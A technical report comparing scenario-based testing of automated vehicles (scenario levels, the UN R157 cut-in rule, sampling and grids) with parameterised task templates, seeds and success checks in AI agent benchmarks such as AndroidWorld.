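# Parameterised task families and scenario hierarchies in AI agent benchmarks

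## How driving engineers describe a test at three levels of detail

A parameterised task family is a set of tests that share one design and differ in details such as names, amounts, dates or the look of a screen. A scenario hierarchy describes a test at several levels of detail, from a sentence in ordinary language to a single case with every value fixed. Engineers who test automated vehicles developed such a hierarchy during the 2010s. Benchmarks for AI agents (programs in which a language model operates software to complete a task) now contain task families with thousands of members, though their builders mostly use other terms for them. This report starts with the driving version because its definitions are clearer.

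### Why distance driven fell short as proof

Car makers have traditionally shown that a driver-assistance system is safe by driving it a very long way, on test grounds and public roads. This works reasonably well when a human driver can correct the system's mistakes. Without a driver, the evidence has to cover everything the driver used to do, and the accidents that matter most are rare. In 2012, German police recorded 3,375 fatal accidents over 709 billion km driven in the country, or one for every 210 million km.

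If fatal accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a vehicle exactly as dangerous as the average would be expected to have three in 630 million km, but would still cover that distance without any about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). So a vehicle would have to drive at least 630 million km without a fatal accident to show, at the usual 5% error level, that it is safer than the average. A vehicle twice as safe as the average would pass this test only about 22% of the time. To give it an even chance of passing, the manufacturer would have to drive about 2.1 billion km and allow for a handful of fatal accidents. After a substantial change to the software, the result might no longer hold.

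In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation also estimated that proving safety by distance driven would take millions, if not billions, of miles. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged this approach too expensive for the higher levels of automation. They proposed that engineers vary the driving situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur.

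Some of the distance has now been driven. Waymo's robotaxis had covered hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres in the United States by March 2026, according to TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026). But those vehicles were already in service, and the objection concerned what a manufacturer can show before release. Scenarios also let an engineer who has changed the software test it again in the same situation, which accumulated distance doesn't allow. Regulators have taken up the scenario approach too. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport directorate DGITM, places it at the heart of risk analysis for automated road transport and cites the EU's 2022 rules on automated driving as addressing it.

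### Words, ranges and exact values

ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, divides development into phases. Menzel and colleagues listed what each phase needs from a scenario description. In the concept phase, experts discuss which situations could become hazardous, so they need natural language with an agreed vocabulary. Later, engineers have to turn a requirement such as "keep a safe distance" into metres and state the range of conditions over which it applies, in a notation that software can process. Testers need one exact value for every parameter so that they can repeat a run, and the values must not contradict one another.

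These needs conflict. A sentence that experts can discuss is hard for a machine to execute, and a compact data file is no use in a discussion. A requirement needs ranges that leave room for choice, but a repeatable run needs fixed values. The proposal therefore defines three levels, with a route from each to the next. A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario describes the same situation by parameters, each with a range of values. A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter.

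In their worked example, a car follows a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. The functional version consists of five short statements: the road's layout is "two-lane motorway", its geometry is "curve", the car is in the right lane, the truck is in the right lane, and the car follows the truck. Replacing a term with another from the vocabulary, such as "three-lane motorway" or "straight", creates a different functional scenario.

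To write the logical version, the engineer turns those terms into parameters. The layout becomes two lane widths, each between 2.5 and 3.75 m, and the curve becomes a radius between 300 and 900 m. Each vehicle gets a position along the lane, with ranges of 0 to 100 m and 10 to 110 m. The word "follows" instead becomes a condition that the truck's position must be greater than the car's. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so without this condition, independent draws would often put the car in front of the truck and produce a different scenario.

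The definition also allows an engineer to attach a probability distribution to a parameter's range. In the example every parameter has one, meant to show how often each value occurs in reality. Engineers can learn about ordinary traffic from tests sampled from realistic distributions, but not from tests spread evenly across the ranges. Parameters may also depend on each other, either through a numeric condition (an overtaking vehicle must be faster than the one it overtakes) or through a correlation, as between lane width and curve radius.

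The concrete version has lanes 3 m wide, a radius of 500 m, the car at 60 m and the truck at 80 m. The ranges are continuous, so there are infinitely many other possible versions. Menzel and colleagues recommend picking representative values and combining them, and they cite earlier work that used equivalence classes (stretches of a range within which the tester expects the same behaviour), values at the edges of ranges, and combinatorial methods. Three values for each of the five parameters give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, before the condition removes some. Menzel and colleagues add that this procedure generates tests systematically but doesn't establish when the coverage is good enough.

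The example is deliberately small. It leaves out speeds and vehicle lengths, so the condition as written would accept a truck whose position is one metre ahead of the car's. Adding a truck length would mean rewriting the condition. This is fairly typical, because every new parameter can create new ways for the values to conflict.

### From a scenario to a test case

A concrete scenario describes what happens around the vehicle but does not define what counts as passing. Menzel and colleagues say that to turn it into a test case, the tester must add the system's expected behaviour and the test equipment. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, define a test case more precisely as a concrete scenario plus one or more evaluation criteria. The criteria are not part of the scenario, so testers can use one scenario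 in several tests.

A criterion in their sense has a metric, a threshold or scale to judge it by, and a period in which it applies. One common metric is time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would meet if both kept their present speed. If the car in the example closes on the truck at 5 m/s, the 20 m between their positions gives a time to collision of 4 seconds, ignoring the truck's length. A tester might fail any run in which this time drops below some limit. The period matters because a criterion can be pointless for part of the scenario. For example, Steimle and colleagues say that a test of braking by adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, should apply only while the system is switched on.

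The 2018 definition of a concrete scenario doesn't settle whether such a scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events, as Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. The ambiguity took some years to clear up, but the standards body ASAM now has a name for each meaning. A "trajectory-level" concrete scenario gives the position and state of every participant at every moment. In an "attribute-level" one, the user sets every attribute, but the actual paths emerge only in execution. Tests of a system that makes its own decisions are attribute-level, at least as far as that system is concerned, because the tester can fix everything up to the start but not what the system does next.

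### The abstract level

Ranges work well when only quantities change, but in traffic the participants or the order of events often change too. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a tractor driving at no more than 40 km/h on a rural road with one lane each way. Red cars are stuck behind it and blue cars are approaching in the other lane. At the end, the red cars are at least 50 m ahead of the tractor and the blue cars have passed it, but the description does not specify what happens in between.

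With three red cars and two blue ones, the red cars can overtake in 6 different orders and end up in 6 different orders, and there are 10 ways for the blue cars to slot in between the overtakings. That makes 6 × 6 × 10 = 360 courses of events, even without varying speeds or distances. This is a lower bound, because a red car might also abandon its attempt and drop back. A logical scenario would need parameters that specify all these possibilities and driver models that can carry them out, which Neurohr and colleagues call practically impossible even for numbers this small. An abstract scenario avoids the enumeration by stating formal constraints, here on the beginning and the end, and a tool then searches for courses of events that satisfy them.

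Neurohr and colleagues conclude that, for practical purposes, logical scenarios, which use parameter ranges, are probably as expressive as abstract ones. They prove that some abstract scenarios have no logical equivalent, but the proof needs a scenario that can branch at every instant of continuous time. Such a scenario has more possible histories than there are real numbers, so no finite list of real-valued parameters can label them all. The argument fails if time advances in steps. The remaining difference is the effort of writing the scenario down. Part of the gap between the two levels is also a historical accident. The 2018 definition of a logical scenario explicitly allowed relations between parameters, but practitioners rarely used them, and the common file format for logical scenarios left them out.

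Abstract scenarios save effort, but generating tests from them is harder. With a logical scenario, a computer only has to pick values from ranges, and it can produce thousands of tests in seconds. An abstract scenario requires it to solve a system of constraints, and for some of the logics used, no procedure is guaranteed to find an answer. Abstract scenarios are better for the reverse task, checking whether a recorded drive is an example of the scenario.

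ASAM's standard for its scenario language, OpenSCENARIO DSL, treats abstraction as a matter of degree. Every scenario permits a certain set of behaviours, which ASAM's *Scenario abstraction* calls its "legal space". The set grows as a scenario becomes more abstract. If scenario B permits everything that scenario A permits, then A is a concretisation of B. A scenario in which an emergency vehicle changes lane in front of the tested car is therefore more abstract than one in which a police car does so, although both are abstract scenarios. The levels are ranges on a continuous spectrum, and omitting a single value from a concrete scenario is enough to make it a logical one.

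ASAM also warns that the ranges of a logical scenario can contain combinations that no vehicle could drive. In its sample code, a car drives for 24 seconds, with a starting speed of 0 to 20 km/h, a final speed of 40 to 80 km/h, and start and end positions up to 325 m apart. A car accelerating steadily from rest to 40 km/h covers about 133 m in that time. To cover 325 m, it would have to go well above 40 km/h and then brake, which may not be possible with other values or on a short road. Software tasks have the same problem when parameter values are reasonable individually but impossible together.

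ASAM goes further than Neurohr and colleagues in holding that nobody can convert an abstract scenario into a finite set of logical ones, because the possible locations, speeds and dependencies between them are endless. Endless values alone don't establish this, since a single continuous range already contains infinitely many. The tractor example is a better argument because the possible structures of the events multiply there.

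### The vocabulary of agent benchmarks

From here on, an AI agent means a language model connected to software it can operate. The model receives a request and a view of the current state, such as a screenshot, and outputs an action, such as a tap or a typed command. It then receives the result and chooses another action, until it reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing agents.

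In a payment app, "Send {amount} to {recipient}" is a template, a task with blanks. "Send €40 to Ana" is an instance, with the blanks filled in. Some benchmarks come as a fixed list of tasks, with any blanks already filled in. Others use a random generator to fill the blanks. A number called the seed determines the generator's choices, so the same seed always yields the same amount and recipient. An instance doesn't settle everything the agent will meet. Ana may be the only contact or one of three people with that name, and the app may open in a dark theme or on the wrong page. A configuration is an instance with all such details fixed too.

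A run is one attempt by an agent at one configuration. A program called the success check then determines whether the agent did the task, usually by inspecting the final state of the software. Here it might check for exactly one new payment, of €40, to the right Ana. This kind of check doesn't examine the steps the agent took, whereas a driving criterion such as time to collision applies throughout part of the run.

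The success rate is the share of runs that pass. It is an estimate of the agent's true rate, and it is imprecise when there are few runs. A confidence interval shows how imprecise by giving a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. An agent that passes 14 of 20 independent runs has a success rate of 70% and a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%. If it passes 140 of 200, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

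As a first approximation, the two vocabularies line up like this:

| Driving | Agent benchmarks | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | Description of the task in words | "The user pays a contact" |
| Abstract scenario | No settled term; a rule that generates tasks of differing structure | Any request that ends with a contact being paid, by whatever steps |
| Logical scenario | Template, plus the permitted values for its blanks and surroundings | "Send {amount} to {recipient}", €1 to €500, any stored contact, either theme |
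| Concrete scenario | Configuration | €40 to Ana, three contacts called Ana, dark theme, home screen |
| Test case | Configuration plus success check | The same, and exactly one new payment of €40 to the right Ana |

The instance is missing from the table because it has no exact counterpart. All its blanks have values, but it leaves the stored data and the screen open, and under ASAM's rule a scenario with anything left open is still logical. A seed also doesn't make a run repeatable in the way a driving engineer would want. It fixes the task, but the language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so two runs at the same configuration can end differently. Distributions match even less closely. In the car-and-truck example, they represent how often each value occurs on real roads. A benchmark's generator may draw amounts evenly between €1 and €500 just because that was easiest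 to program, and a success rate over its instances is then an average weighted by the programmer's choices.

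## The motorway cut-in, from a written rule to thousands of test runs

In a motorway cut-in, a slower car moves into another car's lane just ahead of it. An international regulation gives a formula for which resulting collisions an automated car must avoid, and researchers have published data on how real drivers cut in. This one situation can therefore be followed from a one-sentence description to individual test runs.

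The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches without input from the driver. Drivers may use them only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version entered into force in January 2021, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*, and limited the systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, an amended version has allowed up to 130 km/h if the system can also change lanes by itself to bring the car to a safe stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records that the responsible UN working party adopted draft supplements in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. These concern safety management and use across several countries, and would not change the cut-in rule.

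### Which collisions the system must avoid

"Another car cuts in" is the functional scenario. The logical scenario needs at least four parameters: the automated car's speed, the other car's speed, the gap between them, and the other car's sideways speed. The regulation's guidance lists others that a tester may add, such as lane width, road grip, curvature and lighting.

The rule covers a car that cuts in at a steady speed, lower than that of the automated car. Its sideways movement must be visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front wheel reaches a line 0.3 m beyond the lane marking. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

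v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference between the two speeds. Multiplying by v turns this time into a gap, v² / (2 × 6 m/s²) + v × 0.35 s. The first term is the distance the automated car needs to lose the speed difference while braking at 6 m/s². The second is the distance it closes in 0.35 seconds before the brakes act.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h. The difference is 5.56 m/s, so the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 m. The system has to avoid the collision if the gap is 5 m, but this rule doesn't require it to if the gap is 4 m. At 130 and 80 km/h the limit is about 1.5 seconds, or 21 m. The formula uses only the difference in speed, so 130 and 110 km/h give the same 4.5 m as 60 and 40.

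Sideways speed matters because the rule applies only if the wheel takes at least 0.72 seconds to reach the line. A wheel that starts 1.2 m from the line and moves across at a steady 1 m/s takes 1.2 seconds, but above about 1.7 m/s it takes less than 0.72 seconds. Even then, a more general clause requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely and without causing another. The system also must not switch itself off because a crash looks likely.

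The regulation's requirements are worded so that testers can derive pass and fail criteria for any combination of values within the system's limits. Testers can therefore use one formula to turn every concrete cut-in in the logical scenario into a test case.

### Two reference drivers

The United Nations text offers two models of a competent and careful human driver as guidance for classifying how hard a cut-in is. A cut-in is preventable if the modelled driver would avoid the crash. The driver in model 1 waits for a clear sign of danger and then brakes hard, while the driver in model 2 anticipates the danger and starts braking gently.

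| | Model 1 (reacts) | Model 2 (anticipates) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, and the time to collision is under 2 s | Either of two safety measures rises above zero |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Build-up of braking | 0.6 s to reach full braking | 12.65 m/s² per second |
| Strength of braking | 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) | 4 m/s² in comfort, 6 m/s² at most |
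| Further assumptions | None | The other car may brake at 7 m/s²; 2 m remain when both have stopped |

At 60 and 40 km/h, model 1 needs a gap of about 10 m when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before braking starts, 2.9 m while the brakes build up and 0.7 m at full braking. If the other car moves across at 1 m/s and its wheel has 0.825 m left to travel, the 10 m gap shrinks to about 5.4 m by the time the wheel reaches the line used in the rule. The rule's limit at that line is 4.5 m, so in this case the rule is slightly stricter than the model. According to the guidance, such a difference is possible because an automated system may prevent some crashes that a human could not.

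Model 2 uses two measures that run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). The "proactive" measure is calculated as if the other car braked to a stop, and the "critical" measure as if it kept its speed. At 60 and 40 km/h, the proactive measure rises above zero at a gap of about 42 m. From then on, model 2 brakes lightly if the other car is moving towards its lane, whereas model 1 does not class the situation as dangerous until the gap is down to 11 m. Neither model steers, so a crash that a driver could avoid only by swerving counts as unpreventable.

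The approval authority chooses the values for the track tests and has to include both difficult cut-ins and some in which a collision is unavoidable. Under the method based on model 1, a collision is avoidable if braking at less than 5 m/s² would prevent it and unavoidable if even 7.6 m/s² would not. Cut-ins between those limits are difficult. Under the method based on model 2, a cut-in is difficult once the critical measure reaches 0.9. Whether a test counts as difficult can therefore depend on which model the authority prefers. For unavoidable collisions, the manufacturer only has to show that the system doesn't change its behaviour unreasonably.

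### Values from recorded traffic

The regulation doesn't specify how often different cut-ins occur or give ranges for all their parameters. An early public implementation turned the regulation's tests into 15 executable scenarios, each with a single set of values. *The ConScenD Dataset* (Tenbrock, König and colleagues, 2021) instead took values from highD, a collection of drone recordings of real traffic at six motorway sites around Cologne. The recordings cover more than 16 hours, about 110,000 vehicles and 44,500 km of driving. Drivers don't notice the drone, so they drive as usual.

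Tenbrock and colleagues treated each recorded vehicle in turn as the automated one and searched for lane changes and braking by the cars around it. They kept cases in which the vehicle treated as automated started at no more than 70 km/h, since the regulation's limit was then 60 km/h. This left 136 cut-ins and 38 cases of a braking car ahead. With cases of cars swerving within their lane, the dataset contained more than 340 concrete scenarios.

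Nine parameters describe each cut-in, including both cars' speeds, the gap and the distance the other car covers while changing lane. The researchers put the values into a template in the OpenSCENARIO format so a simulator can replay the cut-in with an automated system in place of the original driver. The replay approximates the sideways movement with a smooth sine curve, which differs from the recorded path by 0.40 m (root mean square) and tends to make the lane change slightly gentler.

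Values taken from one recorded event can occur together, which independent draws from ranges don't guarantee. However, ordinary traffic contains few extremes. The regulation's test for a braking lead car requires deceleration of at least 6 m/s², but the hardest braking in the extracted cases was 3.3 m/s². The highD recordings contain no accidents. Eight of the 136 cut-ins began with a gap of less than 5 m, although this is only dangerous if the car cutting in is slower than the car behind or then brakes.

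Most vehicles in highD were travelling at 100 to 130 km/h, so the speed filter removed most of the data. Now that the regulation allows 130 km/h, a new extraction could use far more of it.

### Weighting by exposure

Recordings can also show how often each kind of cut-in happens, which safety engineers call its exposure. Suppose a system fails in 20% of cut-ins with a short gap and 0.1% of those with a long one. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of about 10%. If only 2% of real cut-ins have a short gap, the failure rate on the road would be 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.5%.

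Multiplying the 0.5% by the number of cut-ins per kilometre would give failures per kilometre. As Tenbrock and colleagues note, risk typically depends on severity too, so an engineer might give more weight to crashes at a high speed difference.

The exposure figures are estimates, and they are least certain for the rare cases that matter most. Eight of the 136 cut-ins had short gaps, which is 5.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 11%. That interval assumes the cut-ins are independent, although they come from only six sites. In the invented example, raising the share of short gaps from 2% to 4% would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.9%. A kind of cut-in that never appears among the 136 could still make up about 2% of all cut-ins. Dividing 136 by 44,500 km would not give a valid rate per kilometre, because vehicles above the speed filter drove most of that distance.

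### How fast a grid grows

A simulator can run many more cut-ins than a drone can record. Under the regulation, manufacturers may use simulation to support their safety case if they show that it agrees with physical tests, but simulation cannot replace the required track and road tests.

The simplest plan is a grid, which tests every combination of the values chosen for each parameter, as in the car-and-truck example. Four parameters with 20 values each give 20⁴ = 160,000 runs. If each run takes ten seconds of computing, a thousand computers can finish in less than half an hour. Ten parameters give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³ runs, which would take the same computers more than 3,000 years. Ten parameters is realistic, because ConScenD uses nine for a cut-in without varying grip, curvature or lighting.

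A grid of 20 values is also fairly coarse. If the values are evenly spaced over gaps from 0 to 100 m, they are 5.3 m apart. At 60 and 40 km/h the limit in the rule is 4.5 m, so zero would be the only value below it. Halving the spacing would multiply the 160,000 runs by about 16 and the 10¹³ by about 1,000. A tester could instead place more values near the limit, but a particular system may start to fail somewhere else.

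Before the paper on abstract scenarios, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) made the general point in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* that replacing a continuous range with a list of values always leaves gaps where safety violations may go unnoticed. But very fine lists produce many redundant tests.

### Sampling and search

Random sampling avoids the multiplication. The tester draws a value for every parameter from its distribution, respecting any constraints, runs the resulting cut-in and repeats. The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the number of runs and on the rate itself, but not directly on the number of parameters. Rare failures still take many runs to measure. If a system fails in one cut-in out of 100,000, it takes about ten million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Road testing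 has the same problem with distance driven, although simulated runs are much cheaper.

Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs needed by drawing dangerous values more often than they occur in real traffic. To correct for this, the tester weights each run by its real probability divided by its probability in the test. In the invented example, short gaps make up 2% of real cut-ins, but a tester could use them in half the runs. Each short-gap run then has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and each long-gap run has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. Out of 10,000 runs, the system would fail about 1,000 with short gaps and 5 with long gaps. The weighted total is 1,000 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96 = 49.8 failures, which is again about 0.5% of 10,000.

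Plain random sampling would need about 24,000 runs for the same precision. The reduction in runs is modest because one long-gap failure counts as much as 49 short-gap ones, so a few more or fewer long-gap failures noticeably change the result. If the system never failed at long gaps, the reduction would be almost thirtyfold. Importance sampling therefore works best when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures are.

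Another approach is to search for failures with an optimiser, a program that adjusts the parameters to maximise a score. Here the score is a criticality metric, which rises with the danger in each run, for example as the smallest time to collision falls. The optimiser runs some cut-ins, compares their scores and moves towards the values that raised them, such as a slightly shorter gap. Without restrictions it would soon reach crashes that nobody could avoid, so the tester has to limit it to cut-ins that the rule or a reference driver classes as avoidable. The search can find a failure in far fewer runs than a grid, but it concentrates on dangerous cut-ins, so the proportion of its runs that fail can't be used to estimate the failure rate in traffic.

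Such a search relies on smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters causes only a small change in the outcome. If a 9 m gap is a little worse than a 10 m gap, it makes sense to try 8 m. Neurohr and colleagues say that scenario-based testing often assumes smoothness, including when testers extend one run's result to similar cases. They doubt that this assumption is safe for automated vehicles, whose perception often relies on machine learning and can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input. Random sampling can estimate an overall failure rate without smoothness, but testers need smoothness to conclude that a particular untested cut-in would pass.

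A search can also miss entire groups of dangerous cut-ins. One group might have short gaps and a separate one very fast sideways movement, and an optimiser that moves towards the first may never find the second. Neurohr and colleagues suggest repeating the search from different starting points or with different step lengths. They add that one metric is unlikely to capture every kind of danger, and that someone has to justify the threshold above which a run counts as critical.

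### What a sample can support

If 3,000 randomly drawn cut-ins produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for fatal accidents. In Neurohr and colleagues' formal account, this probability always refers to a particular logical scenario, a way of drawing values from it, a simulator, and a metric with its threshold. To apply the result to real roads, the tester has to assume that the recorded sites represent the roads where the system will operate, that the simulator reproduces what matters about the car and its sensors, and that the metric reflects real danger. The confidence interval doesn't account for the possibility that one of these assumptions is wrong. Neurohr and colleagues also doubt that a simple success ratio is a good way to judge safety goals, though they accept that it can be adequate for comfort functions.

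A missing parameter is harder to notice. Suppose the tester left out road grip, so every simulated road is dry. A car travelling at 60 km/h that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of 4.5 m when another car cuts in at 40 km/h. On a road slippery enough to limit braking to 4 m/s², it needs 5.8 m. With a 5 m gap, the car would avoid a collision on the dry road but not on the slippery one. The tester could run all 160,000 combinations and report complete coverage without discovering this, because coverage is measured only against the combinations in the grid.

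Whole scenarios can be missing too. Tenbrock and colleagues discarded cut-ins that began or ended outside the camera's view, partly to exclude abandoned and double lane changes, which would have distorted the data. The exclusion was reasonable for their purpose, but it left out drivers who start to cut in, drop back and try again, and no values of the dataset's nine parameters describe that behaviour.

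Neurohr and colleagues argue that testers must either give evidence that their set of scenarios is complete or justify what they leave out. Expert analysis can't guarantee completeness, and recordings help only with what shows up in them. Two ISO standards make scenario sets more uniform. ISO 34502 (2022) sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, and ISO 34504 (2024) deals with categorising scenarios. Shared categories make tests easier to compare, but testers can still all overlook the same category and leave it untested.

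Some gaps can't be closed before release because the situations don't exist yet. Neurohr and colleagues mention new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and human drivers who change their behaviour once automated cars are common. They conclude that manufacturers have to keep monitoring their vehicles in service and updating the tests.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and report continuously on performance, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). CTV News reported that a forum official expected the regulations to enter into force in January 2027, although UN News had given a date of about a month after adoption. In March 2026 the co-chair of the group behind the drafts said they depend less on strict test methods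 and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

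## AndroidWorld and phone tasks with randomly filled blanks

A benchmark that fills its templates at random needs a success check that works whatever the blanks contain, just as the UN's cut-in formula gives testers a correct outcome for any combination of speeds and gaps. AndroidWorld, which researchers at Google released in 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, has such a check for each of its 116 templates. The templates cover everyday jobs in 20 Android apps, such as logging an expense, texting someone an address or looking up an appointment.

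### One calendar task from start to finish

One template tells the agent to create a calendar event and has seven blanks: the year, month, day, hour, title, description and duration. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle that every task goes through, which runs as follows for the calendar task.

1. A random generator draws a value for each blank. With one seed, the event might be "Budget review" on 21 October 2023 at 14:00, lasting 45 minutes.
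2. Set-up code prepares the phone, which is an emulator (a program that imitates a Pixel 6 running Android 13). It sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, so that "tomorrow" always means the same date, and puts the app's stored data into a known state.
3. The agent attempts the task, with a limit of 34 steps. The limits are typically twice the number of steps a person needs.
4. The success check looks in the calendar app's database for an event with the drawn values.
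5. Clean-up code removes what the task left behind.

A few templates, such as setting a timer without starting it, leave nothing useful in storage, so the check uses the screen contents instead.

Set-up is more elaborate when the task depends on existing data. If the agent has to delete all events on a certain day, the code first adds events on that day and others that should remain. If the agent has to answer a question, such as which events are on a given date, the code inserts the events that make up the answer and then adds random events on other dates, so that the expected answer stays correct.

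### A check for every value

A template's check has to compute the right answer from the randomly drawn values, whereas a programmer can write a fixed task's answer into the check and test it once. A mistake in a template's check may show up only for some values. Rawles and colleagues say that writing such checks takes significantly more effort than generating the values. During development, six volunteers with programming skills worked through the tasks and found more than 30 bugs.

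Users have kept finding defects in the tasks. *MAPLE* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) lists 13 of the 116 as defective. One asks the agent to delete every recipe that uses a certain ingredient, but the generator sometimes picks an ingredient, such as black garlic, that no recipe in the app contains. This resembles the problem ASAM warns about, where parameters combine in ways that no vehicle could drive. In another task, the agent has to merge three notes into a new one. The note app adds an ending such as ".md" to the file name, but the check looks for the name without it.

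The *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* from Midscene, which makes a tool for automating user interfaces, lists further corrections. In one template, the task is to identify the first event after a given time. Models differed on whether to count an event starting at exactly that time, so Midscene moved the boundary case one minute later. Two other checks used 1 as the phone's minimum brightness setting, but the minimum is 0.

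The wrong brightness value penalises a correct agent on every seed. The missing ingredient causes trouble only on seeds that draw it, which makes scores vary between seeds for reasons unrelated to the agent. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that AndroidWorld has no automatic way to check in advance that every possible draw is feasible.

Some of the 13 tasks may be hard rather than defective. Wang and colleagues include one that requires the agent to open every music track to find its length, which they say uses up the permitted steps. Midscene's agent passed that task on its first attempt, although with a limit of 120 planning cycles. When Wang and colleagues tripled the step limits for their own agent, its success rate on the whole benchmark rose from 75.9% to 81.0%.

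### Templates and instances in other benchmarks

Rawles and colleagues compare AndroidWorld with earlier benchmarks by counting templates and the average number of instances for each.

| Benchmark | Software | Templates | Instances per template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Small artificial web pages | 114 | Unlimited |
| WebArena | Simulated websites | 241 | 3.3 |
| WorkArena | Enterprise web software | 29 | 622.4 |
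| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 369 | 1 |
| AndroidWorld | Android apps | 116 | Unlimited |

WebArena has about 800 task instances and WorkArena about 18,000, while OSWorld is a list of fixed tasks. MiniWoB++ had unlimited instances years before AndroidWorld, but on toy pages whose designers controlled all the information needed to check the result. AndroidWorld extended unlimited instances to real apps by reading and writing the files and databases where those apps keep their data.

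"Unlimited" somewhat overstates the variety. About a third of AndroidWorld's templates have no blanks in the request. Some of these still vary because the stored data change, as in "Delete the newest note in Markor", a note app. Others, such as "Take one photo" and "Turn wifi off", are much the same on every seed. Many of the values that fill blanks in the other templates differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as one random event title instead of another.

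### The seed experiment

In 2024, Rawles and colleagues tested their own agent, M3A, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. M3A used a text list of the elements on the screen to choose an action, carried it out, compared the screen before and after, and wrote itself a short note on what had happened. Its headline score of 30.6% came from a single seed. In a separate analysis with three seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%.

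With one instance per template, the best and worst of the three differ by about eight tasks out of 116. A later section covers whether that difference is more than chance. A new seed changes every parameterised task at once, so these totals can't show which parameter values mattered.

In a second, more informative experiment, Rawles and colleagues tested the agent on five templates: editing a note, adding an expense, deleting a calendar event, deleting a file, and counting the week's sports activities. They ran the agent on each template 20 times with the same seed, which kept the task identical, and 20 times with different seeds.

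With the fixed seed, the agent failed all 20 attempts at each of two tasks, adding an expense and editing a note. The 95% interval for the success rate runs only up to about 16%, but it applies only to that particular expense and that particular edit. With varied seeds, the same agent succeeded fairly often on both templates, and the differences were statistically significant. If seeds made no difference, the chance of two or more significant results in five comparisons would be about 2% (at the 5% level, treating the comparisons as independent). In both cases, the researchers could also see the cause.

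For the expense, the cause was the category, which the agent has to pick from a row that scrolls sideways. The agent could select "Housing" and "Social", which are visible from the start, but it never worked out how to scroll to "Food" and "Other". For the note, one blank determines whether the agent has to add text at the top, add it at the bottom, or replace what is there. Replacing is the hardest, because the agent has to press and hold, select the old text and delete it before typing. Since this blank changes the procedure as well as the content, the template is closer to several tasks than to one.

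The expense categories fell into two groups, visible and hidden, which behaved like the equivalence classes that driving engineers use. Suppose half the categories are hidden, and an agent always succeeds with visible ones and never with hidden ones. Its success rate on the template is 50%, but a test with a single seed will give either 0% or 100%, however often the tester repeats it. More seeds would give a figure near 50%, and sorting the runs by category would explain it. As with the cut-ins, exposure also matters. People probably log food, a hidden category, more often than most other things, so a real user might see the agent fail more than half the time.

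Results also differed between runs with the same seed, and so the same values. Rawles and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model. On a different phone, a Pixel 5 with Android 12, the agent scored 28.4%, within the range of its scores on the three seeds.

### Scores in late 2026

A later system has overcome M3A's inability to scroll sideways. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, February 2026) reports that a system from the company Minitap completed all 116 tasks. It divides the work among six specialised agents and, after typing, reads the text field back to confirm that the text arrived. Minitap's first attempt, with a single agent, scored 64%. Two software engineers recruited by Rawles and colleagues scored 80% with one attempt at each task. They failed mostly because they misread instructions or made slips such as a wrong file extension.

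Using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Midscene passed 108 tasks on the first attempt (93.1%) and 113 within three attempts. Midscene had first made its corrections to the checks, so its results aren't strictly comparable with Minitap's, which came from the unmodified benchmark. Minitap's perfect score also means that each of the 13 tasks on Wang and colleagues' list is possible on at least one draw.

Wang and colleagues cite two other systems that score 97.4% and 94.8%, a difference of three tasks. They add that such entries often rely on hand-written rules for particular apps. Random blanks prevent a developer from storing the right taps for one particular event, but the developer can still write down how the calendar app works because the 20 apps and 116 templates never change.

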